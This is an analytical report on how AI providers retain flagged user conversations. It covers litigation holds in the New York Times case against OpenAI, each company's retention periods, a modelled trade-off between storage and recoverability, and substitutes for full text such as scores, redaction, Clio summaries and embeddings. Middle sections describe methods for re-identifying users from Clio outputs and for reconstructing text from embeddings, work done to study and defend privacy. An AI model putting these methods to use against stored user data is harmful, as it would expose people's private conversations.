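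The order put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe. Article 6 of the GDPR lets a company keep data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American judge's order does not count. OpenAI could still rely on its legitimate interests and on the exception for legal claims, although it would have had trouble explaining why a dispute about American copyright required keeping millions of Europeans' deleted chats. It said only that it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the demand did not match its privacy standards.

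OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the terms in October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to continue saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them apparently small news sites, wherever the users were.

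Wang's order did not distinguish between flagged and unflagged chats. If someone confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI may therefore still have it in its legal store. It would be there because of a lawsuit over newspaper articles, and keeping it does nothing for safety. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the store, and only to meet legal obligations.

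### Twenty million chats for the plaintiffs

OpenAI later had to hand over chats that predated everything saved under the May order. The news outlets originally asked for 1.4 billion conversations, but the two sides then focused on a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the company offered to search the sample and give the Times only the relevant conversations. The Times refused, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing personal details.

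OpenAI objected that nearly all of these people had nothing to do with the case. The court answered that chats without news content can also be evidence, because they bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. If people mostly use ChatGPT for emails and homework, for example, that may support the company's claim that the chatbot does not compete with newspapers. A search for copied articles would have left those chats out.

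Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three protections that Wang considered sufficient: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order limiting what the lawyers could do with the evidence. Judge Stein agreed on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. The authors' lawyers would also get the sample, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), so another group of strangers could read it.

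On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may be more revealing than later chats. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes Wang's instruction that the parties agree on a way to remove users' identities. It also quotes her finding that the OpenAI employee who had testified about the company's data was not properly prepared.

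That employee's second deposition, in April, led to the present dispute. On 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say his testimony showed that the company could search its logs for their articles, though it had told the court for two years that it could not. They also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some after the May 2025 order, and substituted other logs for millions of those they had requested for the sample. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

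The plaintiffs want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that the full logs would have shown widespread copying. They also want jurors to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. Under Rule 37(e), that would require proof that OpenAI meant to deprive the plaintiffs of the evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, and it had not decided the underlying fair use question by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) described the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

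The plaintiffs say in the motion that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million chats that they became "unusable". OpenAI had argued that handing them over would expose its users. The complaint is directly relevant to storing flagged text, because companies need to remove enough to keep people from being identified without destroying the evidence. Neither side has an incentive to find the right balance, since OpenAI benefits if the plaintiffs learn less, and the plaintiffs don't suffer any of the harm to users.

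Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product at a time. A company that can offer a judge a narrower preservation order has a better chance of getting one, though such a system would not have spared OpenAI the May order, which covered nearly everyone. Pausing deletion selectively would also help with most of the conflicts below, which usually concern only a few records.

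| Duty | Record covered | Period | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 5 | All personal data in a flagged record | No longer than the purpose requires | Investigators may not know yet what they will need |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Data that a user asks the company to erase | One month to answer, or three in complex cases | A lawsuit or appeal may need the same chat |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Event logs of high-risk systems | At least six months, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data protection law may require earlier deletion |
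| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system involved in a serious incident | No alteration that could affect the evaluation until the company tells the authorities | Engineers may want to test a fix at once |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of serious incidents | At least five years | The documents may contain users' personal data |
| SB 53 | A report of a critical safety incident | 15 days to file, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The company may delete the chats behind the report |
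| RAISE Act | A report of a safety incident | 72 hours to file, from January 2027 | A company may have to report before it understands the cause |
| US rules on child abuse images | Contents of a CyberTipline report | At least one year | Customers with ZDR expect no storage |
| Section 2703(f) | Records the provider holds when the request arrives | 90 days, plus 90 on renewal | The user may have deleted the chat and does not know about the copy |
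| Legal hold | Records relevant to an expected or current lawsuit | Until the dispute ends or a court releases them | Users and privacy law may require deletion |

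## How long AI companies keep flagged records, and what a longer period costs

The law sets a minimum retention period for only a few kinds of flagged records. American providers, for example, must preserve the contents of a report of child abuse images for a year. Companies choose their own periods for the rest, and most start from thirty days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives that as the limit for ordinary text sent through its API. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives the same limit for most of the French company's APIs, as does AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for some models on Amazon's cloud. SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot, also stores all API traffic for thirty days by default in case it suspects abuse, according to its *Security* document.

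OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that a saved consumer chat stays until the user deletes it, and that the thirty days start only after that. Claude works in much the same way. Someone who never deletes anything may therefore leave a record going back years, while a careful criminal who deletes every chat leaves a month's worth, unless an exception applies.

### What extends the thirty days

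Once an automated system flags text, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and its classification score for up to seven. The same limits apply to consumers and business customers. The stated rule doesn't require a person to confirm the flag, so these longer periods can also apply to text flagged by mistake.

OpenAI can keep API logs for longer than thirty days if the law requires it, or if this is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. It can also keep deleted ChatGPT chats for security reasons or to meet legal obligations. None of these exceptions has an end date, so a user can't tell whether OpenAI will keep a flagged chat for two months or ten years.

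Google has a different rule for each product. On its cloud platform, Google may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days after a classifier detects suspicious activity. In the Gemini API, it keeps all prompts and answers for 55 days, flagged or not. In the Gemini app, it keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Some of these reviews only check the quality of the answers, so Google can keep a harmless chat longer than a dangerous one that nobody reviewed.

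Microsoft does not say how many days it stores Azure exchanges for human review. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, noticed that a thirty-day limit had disappeared from the company's privacy page and asked on its support forum whether the limit still applied. A Microsoft employee replied that it did, but a forum reply is a weak basis for a bank's compliance policy. Microsoft stores chats with Copilot, its consumer chatbot, for 18 months by default and offers no opt-out from human review of suspected violations.

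SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* makes an exception for text the company is legally required to keep, and gives flagged text as an example. That example is odd because breaking a company's own rules does not usually create a legal duty to keep the evidence.

| Service | Ordinary text | Longer period | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, consumer | 30 days after the user deletes it | Up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Automated flag |
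| Claude, API | 30 days | Up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Automated flag |
| ChatGPT | 30 days after the user deletes it | No limit stated | Security or legal obligations |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | No limit stated | Legal duty or prevention of harm |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default, 72 hours for temporary chats | Up to 3 years | Human review |
| Gemini API | 55 days | None stated | None stated |
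| Google Cloud, ordinary models | No abuse log | Up to 90 days, prompts only | Suspicious activity |
| Azure | No abuse log | No limit stated | Selection for human review |
| Grok API | 30 days | No limit stated | Legal duty, said to include some flags |
| Mistral, most APIs | 30 days | No separate period for flags | Legal duties and disputes |

Several of these periods have grown. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older policy, set a limit of 90 days for keeping business customers' flagged text, about an eighth of the present limit. In September 2025, Google kept flagged cloud prompts for up to 30 days, a third of today's period. In August 2026, Google still offered cloud customers a form for opting out of this logging, but the form was no longer on its page by November. Anthropic, however, used to keep classification scores for seven years for all its products and now does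 so only for flagged chats.

### Notice to users and use in training

Anthropic publishes its two-year retention period for flagged records but does not promise to tell users when a flag has triggered it. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history at once, whether or not it was flagged. Microsoft emails a customer only after it has confirmed abuse, so a customer whose text a reviewer read and cleared may never find out. OpenAI promises business customers with special retention terms written notice before it keeps their flagged text to investigate a severe risk. This is fair to honest customers, but it also alerts anyone misusing the service to the investigation.

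The rules on using flagged text to train safety classifiers vary by company and product. Anthropic reserves the right to train them on flagged consumer chats. Google rules out any training on its API and cloud abuse logs, but its notice for the Gemini app lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as one way it uses chats to protect the public. SpaceXSI promises never to train on API text without permission.

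A company that trains on flagged text has a reason to keep it even when it isn't investigating anyone. Google, for example, disconnects Gemini app chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, then keeps them for three years. Those copies could still improve a classifier, but they are little use for hearing an appeal or spotting a banned user who comes back.

### What a longer period saves

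Suppose a provider flags 1,000 exchanges a day and deletes each record after *W* days. After the first *W* days, the store holds 1,000 × *W* records. A few of these will later turn out to matter, perhaps because a victim complains or the police ask about them. The provider will still have the record only in the share of these cases that someone discovers within *W* days.

Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days, so each undiscovered case has about a 1 in 60 chance of coming to light on any given day. The share discovered within *W* days is then 1 − e^(−*W*/60). The 60 days is an assumption, and real delays could be quite different.

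| Retention period | Records held | Cases saved | Cases saved if one in ten surfaces after 240 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 39% | 35% |
| 55 days | 55,000 | 60% | 54% |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 78% | 70% |
| 180 days | 180,000 | 95% | 86% |
| One year | 365,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Two years | 730,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Extending retention from 30 to 180 days adds 150,000 records and saves another 56 cases in every 100. A further extension to two years looks hard to justify on these figures, because it adds 550,000 records and saves only five more cases in every 100.

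A few very late discoveries strengthen the case for keeping records longer. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI's system flagged the account, and under the assumed curve fewer than two cases in 100 would take that long. The last column shows the results if one case in ten surfaces after exactly 240 days and the other nine follow the original curve. A company that deletes records after 180 days then loses them too early in 14 cases in 100 instead of five, and it has to keep them for at least eight months to help with any of the late cases. A year now looks sensible, though two years still adds almost nothing.

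The average delay rises only from 60 days to 78, so it hardly shows the problem. A company that knew this average and assumed an exponential curve would expect a 180-day store to lose ten cases in 100, not 14. The percentages also count every case equally, so they would greatly understate the harm if the early cases were mostly scams and the late ones included a mass shooting.

A company with a short retention period may never notice that the period is too short. Suppose it deletes everything after 30 days and studies only the cases for which it still has a record. Under the original curve, the average delay in those cases will be about 14 days, although the true average is 60. Thirty days will then seem more than long enough. To measure delays accurately, the company also has to count the inquiries it could not answer, such as police requests for text it had already deleted.

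Police can't close this gap by asking companies to preserve records, because they can ask only once they know about a case. OpenAI (2026) warns police in its policy on government requests that without such a request it may not keep the records in the normal course of business. A court has ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, so OpenAI must have kept them. But OpenAI was under the New York court's order to preserve deleted chats when it banned her account, so her case is weak evidence of how long it normally keeps records.

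### What a longer period exposes

Keeping flagged records longer mainly increases how much a leak exposes, and has less effect on how likely a leak is. Two well-known leaks from 2025 happened because someone had left a database open.

In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company. The logs went back only about three weeks, to 6 January, so a thirty-day retention limit would not have removed any entries.

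Two months later, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported a similar failure at GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. Its database of more than 90,000 files had no password or encryption. The files included users' prompts and sexual images, some of which appeared to show children. Anyone who found the database could have downloaded illegal material, and the real people whose faces appeared in fake pictures could not have got the copies back. Because even one day in an open database is too long for such images, a provider needs to move them to a locked store as soon as it detects them, whatever its retention period.

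A store can also grow because too much data arrives each day. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test of Grok Build, a coding tool from the company now called SpaceXSI. The tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times less. Musk promised that "zero anything whatsoever" would remain of customers' data. It was unclear how long the company had stored the data or whether anyone had looked at it. The wipe removed the risk of a later leak, but it would also have destroyed any evidence of misuse in the uploads.

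A short retention period protects less well against an intruder who stays undetected. An intruder who copies the hypothetical provider's store once gets 30,000 records if the period is 30 days, or 730,000 if it is two years. If the intruder goes unnoticed for 60 days and copies each new record as it arrives, the totals rise to 90,000 and 790,000. That triples the loss from the 30-day store but adds only 8% to the loss from the two-year store. A company that relies on quick deletion therefore also has to detect break-ins quickly.

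### One period or several

Flagged records differ so much that any single retention period will be too long for some and too short for others. Under the assumed curve, the benefit of keeping records for one more day halves every 42 days, while each extra day adds the same burden of 1,000 more records. The best period ends when the benefit of another day falls to the level of that burden. A kind of case that matters twice as much as another therefore justifies only 42 more days, and one that matters 100 times as much justifies about 276 more. If thirty days is right for insults, and threats of mass violence matter 100 times as much, about ten months would be right for the threats, provided the two kinds are otherwise alike.

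Suppose the provider sorts its 1,000 daily flags by severity and keeps the 10 severe ones for two years, the 190 moderate ones for 180 days and the 800 minor ones for 30 days. The store would then hold 65,500 records. Keeping every flag for about 65 days would produce a store of the same size and save 66% of cases. Whether the tiers would save more cases depends on how well the severity labels predict which flags will matter.

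| Labels of 100 flags that later matter | Cases saved with tiers | Cases saved with one period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 severe, 30 moderate, 10 minor | 92 | 66 |
| 20 severe, 30 moderate, 50 minor | 68 | 66 |
| 1 severe, 19 moderate, 80 minor | 51 | 66 |

In the last row, the labels have no predictive value, because later cases come from each tier in proportion to its size. Setting a different retention period for each tier then does worse than using a single period for all records. The company uses most of its storage on the last months of the upper tiers, where it gains little, and loses more than half the cases in the lowest tier.

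OpenAI's staff banned the Tumbler Ridge account but decided that it fell below their threshold for telling the police. The action a company takes against an account may be a safer guide to which records to keep than a label for how dangerous the account seemed. A rule that kept the text behind every ban for a year would have covered the eight months between the ban and the attack, without anyone having to predict the attack. It would also leave time for appeals, which 30 or even 90 days may not. But it could produce a very large store. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic would ban nearly 23 million accounts a year, though not all of them for what a user wrote.

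Companies can also keep different types of record for different periods. Anthropic, for example, keeps scores for longer than text. Mistral keeps most API text for thirty days, email addresses and phone numbers for a year after the user deletes the account, and names for five years. A schedule like this could let a company recognise a returning user long after deleting the text. Mistral promises that staff will use the longer-lived data only for legal obligations and disputes, so its own schedule would not serve this purpose. If a company keeps a list of banned users and the reason for each ban, a leak of the list could do as much damage as a leak of some of the chats.

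A single retention period is easier to explain to users and to automate, and a company can more easily show a court that it followed its schedule. If there are several periods set by severity, staff who fear blame for deleting the wrong record may label too many records severe, until most are kept for the longest period. A company can limit this by capping the share of flagged records that can be assigned the longest period without a second person's approval.

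A company also has to make its shortest tier long enough for reviewers to read the flagged records, because a record can't move to a longer tier once it has been deleted. If the reviewers have a five-week backlog, a thirty-day rule will delete records before anyone has read them.

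## Keeping a score, summary or redacted copy instead of the text

When a company deletes a flagged exchange, it can keep a score, summary or redacted copy in its place. These records usually put the user at less risk than the full text does, so the company can justify keeping them for longer. But each kind leaves out different information, and nobody can recover it once the text is gone.

### Classification scores

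A classifier scores the whole exchange, but the company keeps only a few scores, such as 0.46 for chemical weapons, along with the date, the classifier's version and usually the account.

A company can use stored scores to see whether flags for fraud are rising, or to test a new threshold on old traffic. If it has kept the scores of unflagged exchanges, it can count how many from last month, like the answer in record 4471, scored between 0.45 and the threshold of 0.50. A threshold of 0.45 would have flagged those exchanges too, but the company can't tell from the scores how many of the extra flags would have been right.

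A rising count can also mislead. It may reflect more misuse, a change to the company's classifier, or a popular new game that has people chatting about weapons.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looked for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was. The researchers then grouped the conversations by topic and compared each topic's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic bans the tracking of individuals. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

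The team could find these mistakes because it still had the conversations. With only the scores, it might have mistaken the CVs for a surge in stalking. One weakness of the comparison is that it used another model's ratings as the standard, though that model's ratings had closely matched human ratings in a check of 200 conversations.

A wrong score can stay on file long after the text that would disprove it has been deleted. Under Anthropic's current limits, if a classifier wrongly flagged a job seeker's CV, the score could be kept for seven years, at least five of them without the CV. A correct score can also do harm if it is stolen. A thief who finds a high score for suicide risk next to an email address learns something sensitive about that person even without the conversation.

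### Redacted copies

A redacted copy keeps the exchange but masks the details that identify people. It protects only those people, because instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous without the user's name.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that masks eight kinds of detail in text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI uses an adapted version internally. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Each token gets one of 33 labels, which mark it as ordinary text or as the beginning, middle, end or whole of one of the eight kinds of detail. The software chooses the most likely consistent sequence of labels, so a token can't be labeled as the end of a phone number unless an earlier one is labeled as the beginning.

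OpenAI (2026) gives two measures of the filter's accuracy in the model card. Recall is the share of personal text that the filter masks, and precision is the share of masked text that was personal.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General benchmark | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Legal and medical questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after extra training on a tenth of the training data | 96.0% | 96.3% |
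| Details that follow a clue, such as "my landline number" | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Details with no words around them | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Numbers spelled out as words | 67.4% | 71.5% |

On the general benchmark, the score that combines the two measures (known as F1) is 96%, or 97.4% after OpenAI corrected labels it considered wrong. On legal and medical questions it is 54.5%, partly because the benchmark for those questions counts only the questioner's own details as personal and treats masking anyone else's as an error.

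Even a filter with 98% recall will probably miss something in a long list. The man in Lyon pasted in forty names and forty phone numbers. If the filter had a 2% chance of missing each detail, it would miss one or two of the 80 on average and have about a 20% chance of catching them all. A bare list also contains few clues. In OpenAI's test without clues, the filter caught only 32% of phone numbers, and at that rate it would miss about 27 of his forty.

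*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages, found that Privacy Filter detects email addresses most easily and personal names least easily. In *RedactionBench* (2026), Privacy Filter did worse on logs than on code. This is a bad sign for the records of AI agents, which consist largely of logs. Detection is improving, though. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares a newer detector with Privacy Filter and others. The newer detector had the highest recall in 10 of 14 comparisons using the original datasets' labels.

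Better detection would not help with a message like this invented one, in which the filter has already masked the user's name and email address:

> I'm [PRIVATE_PERSON], the only vet on the island. My husband captains the ferry. I've been taking ketamine from the surgery and the inspector is coming soon. Write him an email from [PRIVATE_EMAIL] explaining why the drug register doesn't add up.

Anyone who lives on the island could name her. The filter worked as designed, since OpenAI built it to keep context that isn't closely tied to a person. The company could change "the only vet on the island" to "someone who works with medicines" and remove the mention of her husband. It would then have to judge, by hand or with another model, how much each remaining fact narrows down who she could be.

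Masking too much can also remove details that reviewers need. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter hides a product's launch date, which identifies nobody. In a threat, the hidden date might be the planned day of an attack. Someone banned for posting a private address may appeal on the grounds that it was a company's head office, and a reviewer who sees only [PRIVATE_ADDRESS] can't check that claim.

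Plain placeholders also make every person look the same. If the company instead replaces each phone number with a consistent code, such as a keyed hash, an investigator can see that two accounts mentioned the same number without learning what it was.

### Summaries and Clio

A summary reduces the exchange to a sentence or two about what the user wanted and perhaps what the model did. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 100 summaries of flagged conversations by hand, 98 were accurate. At that rate, the hypothetical provider's 1,000 daily flags would produce about 20 inaccurate summaries a day, and nobody could tell which ones once the original text was deleted.

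Anthropic built Clio to go a step further and describe groups of conversations, so that analysts could study how people use Claude without reading their chats. It works as follows:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
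3. A method called k-means sorts the lists into groups. It picks a number of centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
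6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
7. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

An example in the paper, from the public WildChat collection of chatbot conversations, shows how much detail disappears. A user wanted a caption for a clip about why local businesses should use video marketing. In Clio's summary, this became "digital marketing". Clio placed the conversation in a group about social media captions, and the broadest heading covered marketing for businesses in general. Replacing "video" with "digital" is harmless here, but a summary that confused two chemicals in the same way could ruin an investigation.

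To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a second set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because Claude was evasive when writing and sorting such material.

A privacy test on 5,000 real conversations used a model to rate how easily each text could identify someone. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The test defined "private" fairly narrowly, so a text that narrowed the user down to a few thousand people did not count. The rating model was right 98% of the time on a separate test.

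Clio is also cheap to run. The paper estimates a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so covering the hypothetical provider's 2 million daily exchanges would cost less than $1,000 a day.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. The 0% result doesn't apply to those runs, which only a few authorised staff can see. One run showed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they revealed a spam network. Staff investigated the accounts before banning them, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

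With the minimum group sizes on, Clio would probably have missed the Tumbler Ridge account, since one person's conversations don't make a large enough group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Outside studies and an attack

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only group descriptions and counts. Because nobody could read the conversations, badly worded questions were hard to catch. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups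 when applied to Claude conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. Anthropic also warns that descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the model is instructed to favour clear descriptions of harm. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. An auditor who wants a rate therefore needs a classifier with fixed categories and a way to check it against the text.

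A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. The team did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, got a more worrying result when they attacked their own copy of Clio. They assumed an attacker who already knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the sample, and could read the resulting descriptions. In tests with Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the attacker learned the person's illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% from guessing. The target chats were artificial, and the main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers tested such checks separately and found them unreliable.

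The attack works less often on larger samples. An attacker who knew five symptoms and answered only when sure succeeded in 26% of cases with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, since an outsider wouldn't know when researchers were sampling chats or what question they were asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a study's designers, or people close to them, might know both.

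A store of flagged records would be an easier target than Claude's general traffic. The hypothetical provider's thirty-day store holds only 30,000 records, and an attacker can add records to it by deliberately triggering a classifier. A company that publishes descriptions of its flagged traffic should therefore set higher minimums than it would for a study of everyday use. Annamalai and colleagues prefer systems with formal guarantees, such as Urania, which mathematically limit how much anyone can learn about one person from the output. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees hard to apply to free text.

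### Embeddings

An embedding represents a prompt as a list of numbers instead of words. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers. If a company discovers a new jailbreak, it can embed the wording and search its store for earlier prompts with similar embeddings, including paraphrases that a search for exact words would miss. The hundreds of variations in a best-of-N attack should mostly have similar embeddings, even if the attacker spread them over several accounts.

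But an embedding can reveal the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to guess the text, compute the embedding of its guess, and revise the guess to bring that embedding closer to the stored one. With one openly available embedding model, the program recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. From short clinical notes with invented patient names, it recovered 89% of the full names.

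Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an older OpenAI embedding model, the program recovered 61% of passages about 32 tokens long but only 8% of those averaging 81. A long dangerous answer is therefore fairly hard to reconstruct in full, but a user's short, personal question can be recovered, much as it can from an unsalted hash.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and also recovered some passwords. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the program to newer commercial models. From text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalisation. All the prompts were 60 to 80 characters long. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health prompts easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes warn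 that organisations that keep only embeddings to minimise their data may still hold recoverable text.

Early attackers needed many examples of texts paired with their embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked pairs, only the ability to send text to the embedding model and see the resulting embeddings. Keeping the model private would block this method, but perhaps only temporarily, since *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a way to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any paired examples.

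A company can make it harder to recover text from an embedding by adding random noise to the embedding's numbers. In one test by Morris and colleagues, noise cut a standard measure of recovered wording to 13% of its original level while making searches only 2% worse. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding the numbers to 8 bits also helps and is simpler. Both defences worked against a program trained on unaltered embeddings, and an attacker who expected them might recover more. Clio embeds a summary instead of the conversation, so anyone who reversed the embedding would recover at most the summary.

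### Choosing a substitute

The table assumes that the company has deleted the full text.

| Record kept | Spotting a trend | Linking accounts | Judging an appeal | Proving what was said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Good, if the classifier stays the same | Poor, since many unrelated accounts get similar scores | No use, since it only repeats the disputed verdict | No use |
| Redacted copy | Good | Good with consistent codes, poor with plain placeholders | Good, unless a masked detail decides the case | Partial, since it no longer matches the original's hash |
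| Summary of one exchange | Good | Fair, if the topic is unusual | Poor, since nobody can check it | No use |
| Group description | Good, even for unexpected topics | No use, unless the company can trace it to accounts | No use | No use |
| Embedding | Good | Good for close variations of a prompt | Poor | Weak, and only if someone has a copy to compare |

All five can reveal a trend, so a company that only wants to follow trends has little reason to keep the text for years. Only the redacted copy helps much with an appeal, but it is also the only one that keeps dangerous instructions intact. For weapons content, a company could delete the model's answer from the copy and keep a chemist's written judgement of it, but nobody could check that judgement if a banned user disputed it.

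Scores and summaries also contain only the information that the company thought to record before deleting the text. For example, OpenAI has changed the criteria it applied to the Tumbler Ridge account, and a summary written under the old criteria might have left out what mattered under the new ones.

A company should therefore do any work that requires the text before deleting it. For example, reviewers could check a random sample of each month's flags, and the company could store the error rate with the scores. An auditor three years later would then see that the classifier flagged 600 exchanges for fraud in March and that reviewers judged about 85% of the sampled flags correct. These monthly figures don't require account names, so the company could remove the names from the scores once the appeal period ends.

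## Leaving the text with the customer

A provider can leave the text with the customer instead of replacing it with a score or summary. OpenAI and Anthropic each developed a system for this in 2026. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, and the provider's software scans them there for misuse. Both systems resulted from a dispute over zero data retention (ZDR).

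### The dispute over thirty days

Anthropic's thirty-day storage rule took effect on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode customers' existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. It applied on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. Customers could keep ZDR for older Claude models, and Anthropic let them turn on storage in one workspace without changing the others.

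The company's main argument was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some of the misuse it had seen involved logins stolen from business customers. A thief using a bank's login looks like the bank, and the best clue is a change in the account's behaviour over time, so storing the text protects the customer in such a case. Anthropic also denied that it wanted the data for training.

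Many regulated companies accepted this reasoning and still could not use the models. Anthropic reports that when these companies let another company store sensitive data, they must notify all of their own customers and update contracts. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Some employees at a bank or law firm have the training and clearance to read it, but Anthropic's reviewers do not.

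OpenAI took advantage of this discontent on 19 August, when it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP) and promised to keep offering ZDR. It noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. By then, OpenAI and its rival disagreed mainly about who should hold the text. They agreed that checking one interaction at a time, as OpenAI already did for ZDR customers, could miss accounts working together or an agent that carried on after someone had told it to stop.

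Anthropic changed its position on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) along with Fable 5.1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers and spoken to every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, said in a statement for the launch, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." In *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Constellation Research judged that customers gained more from the changes to retention and price than from the new models' abilities.

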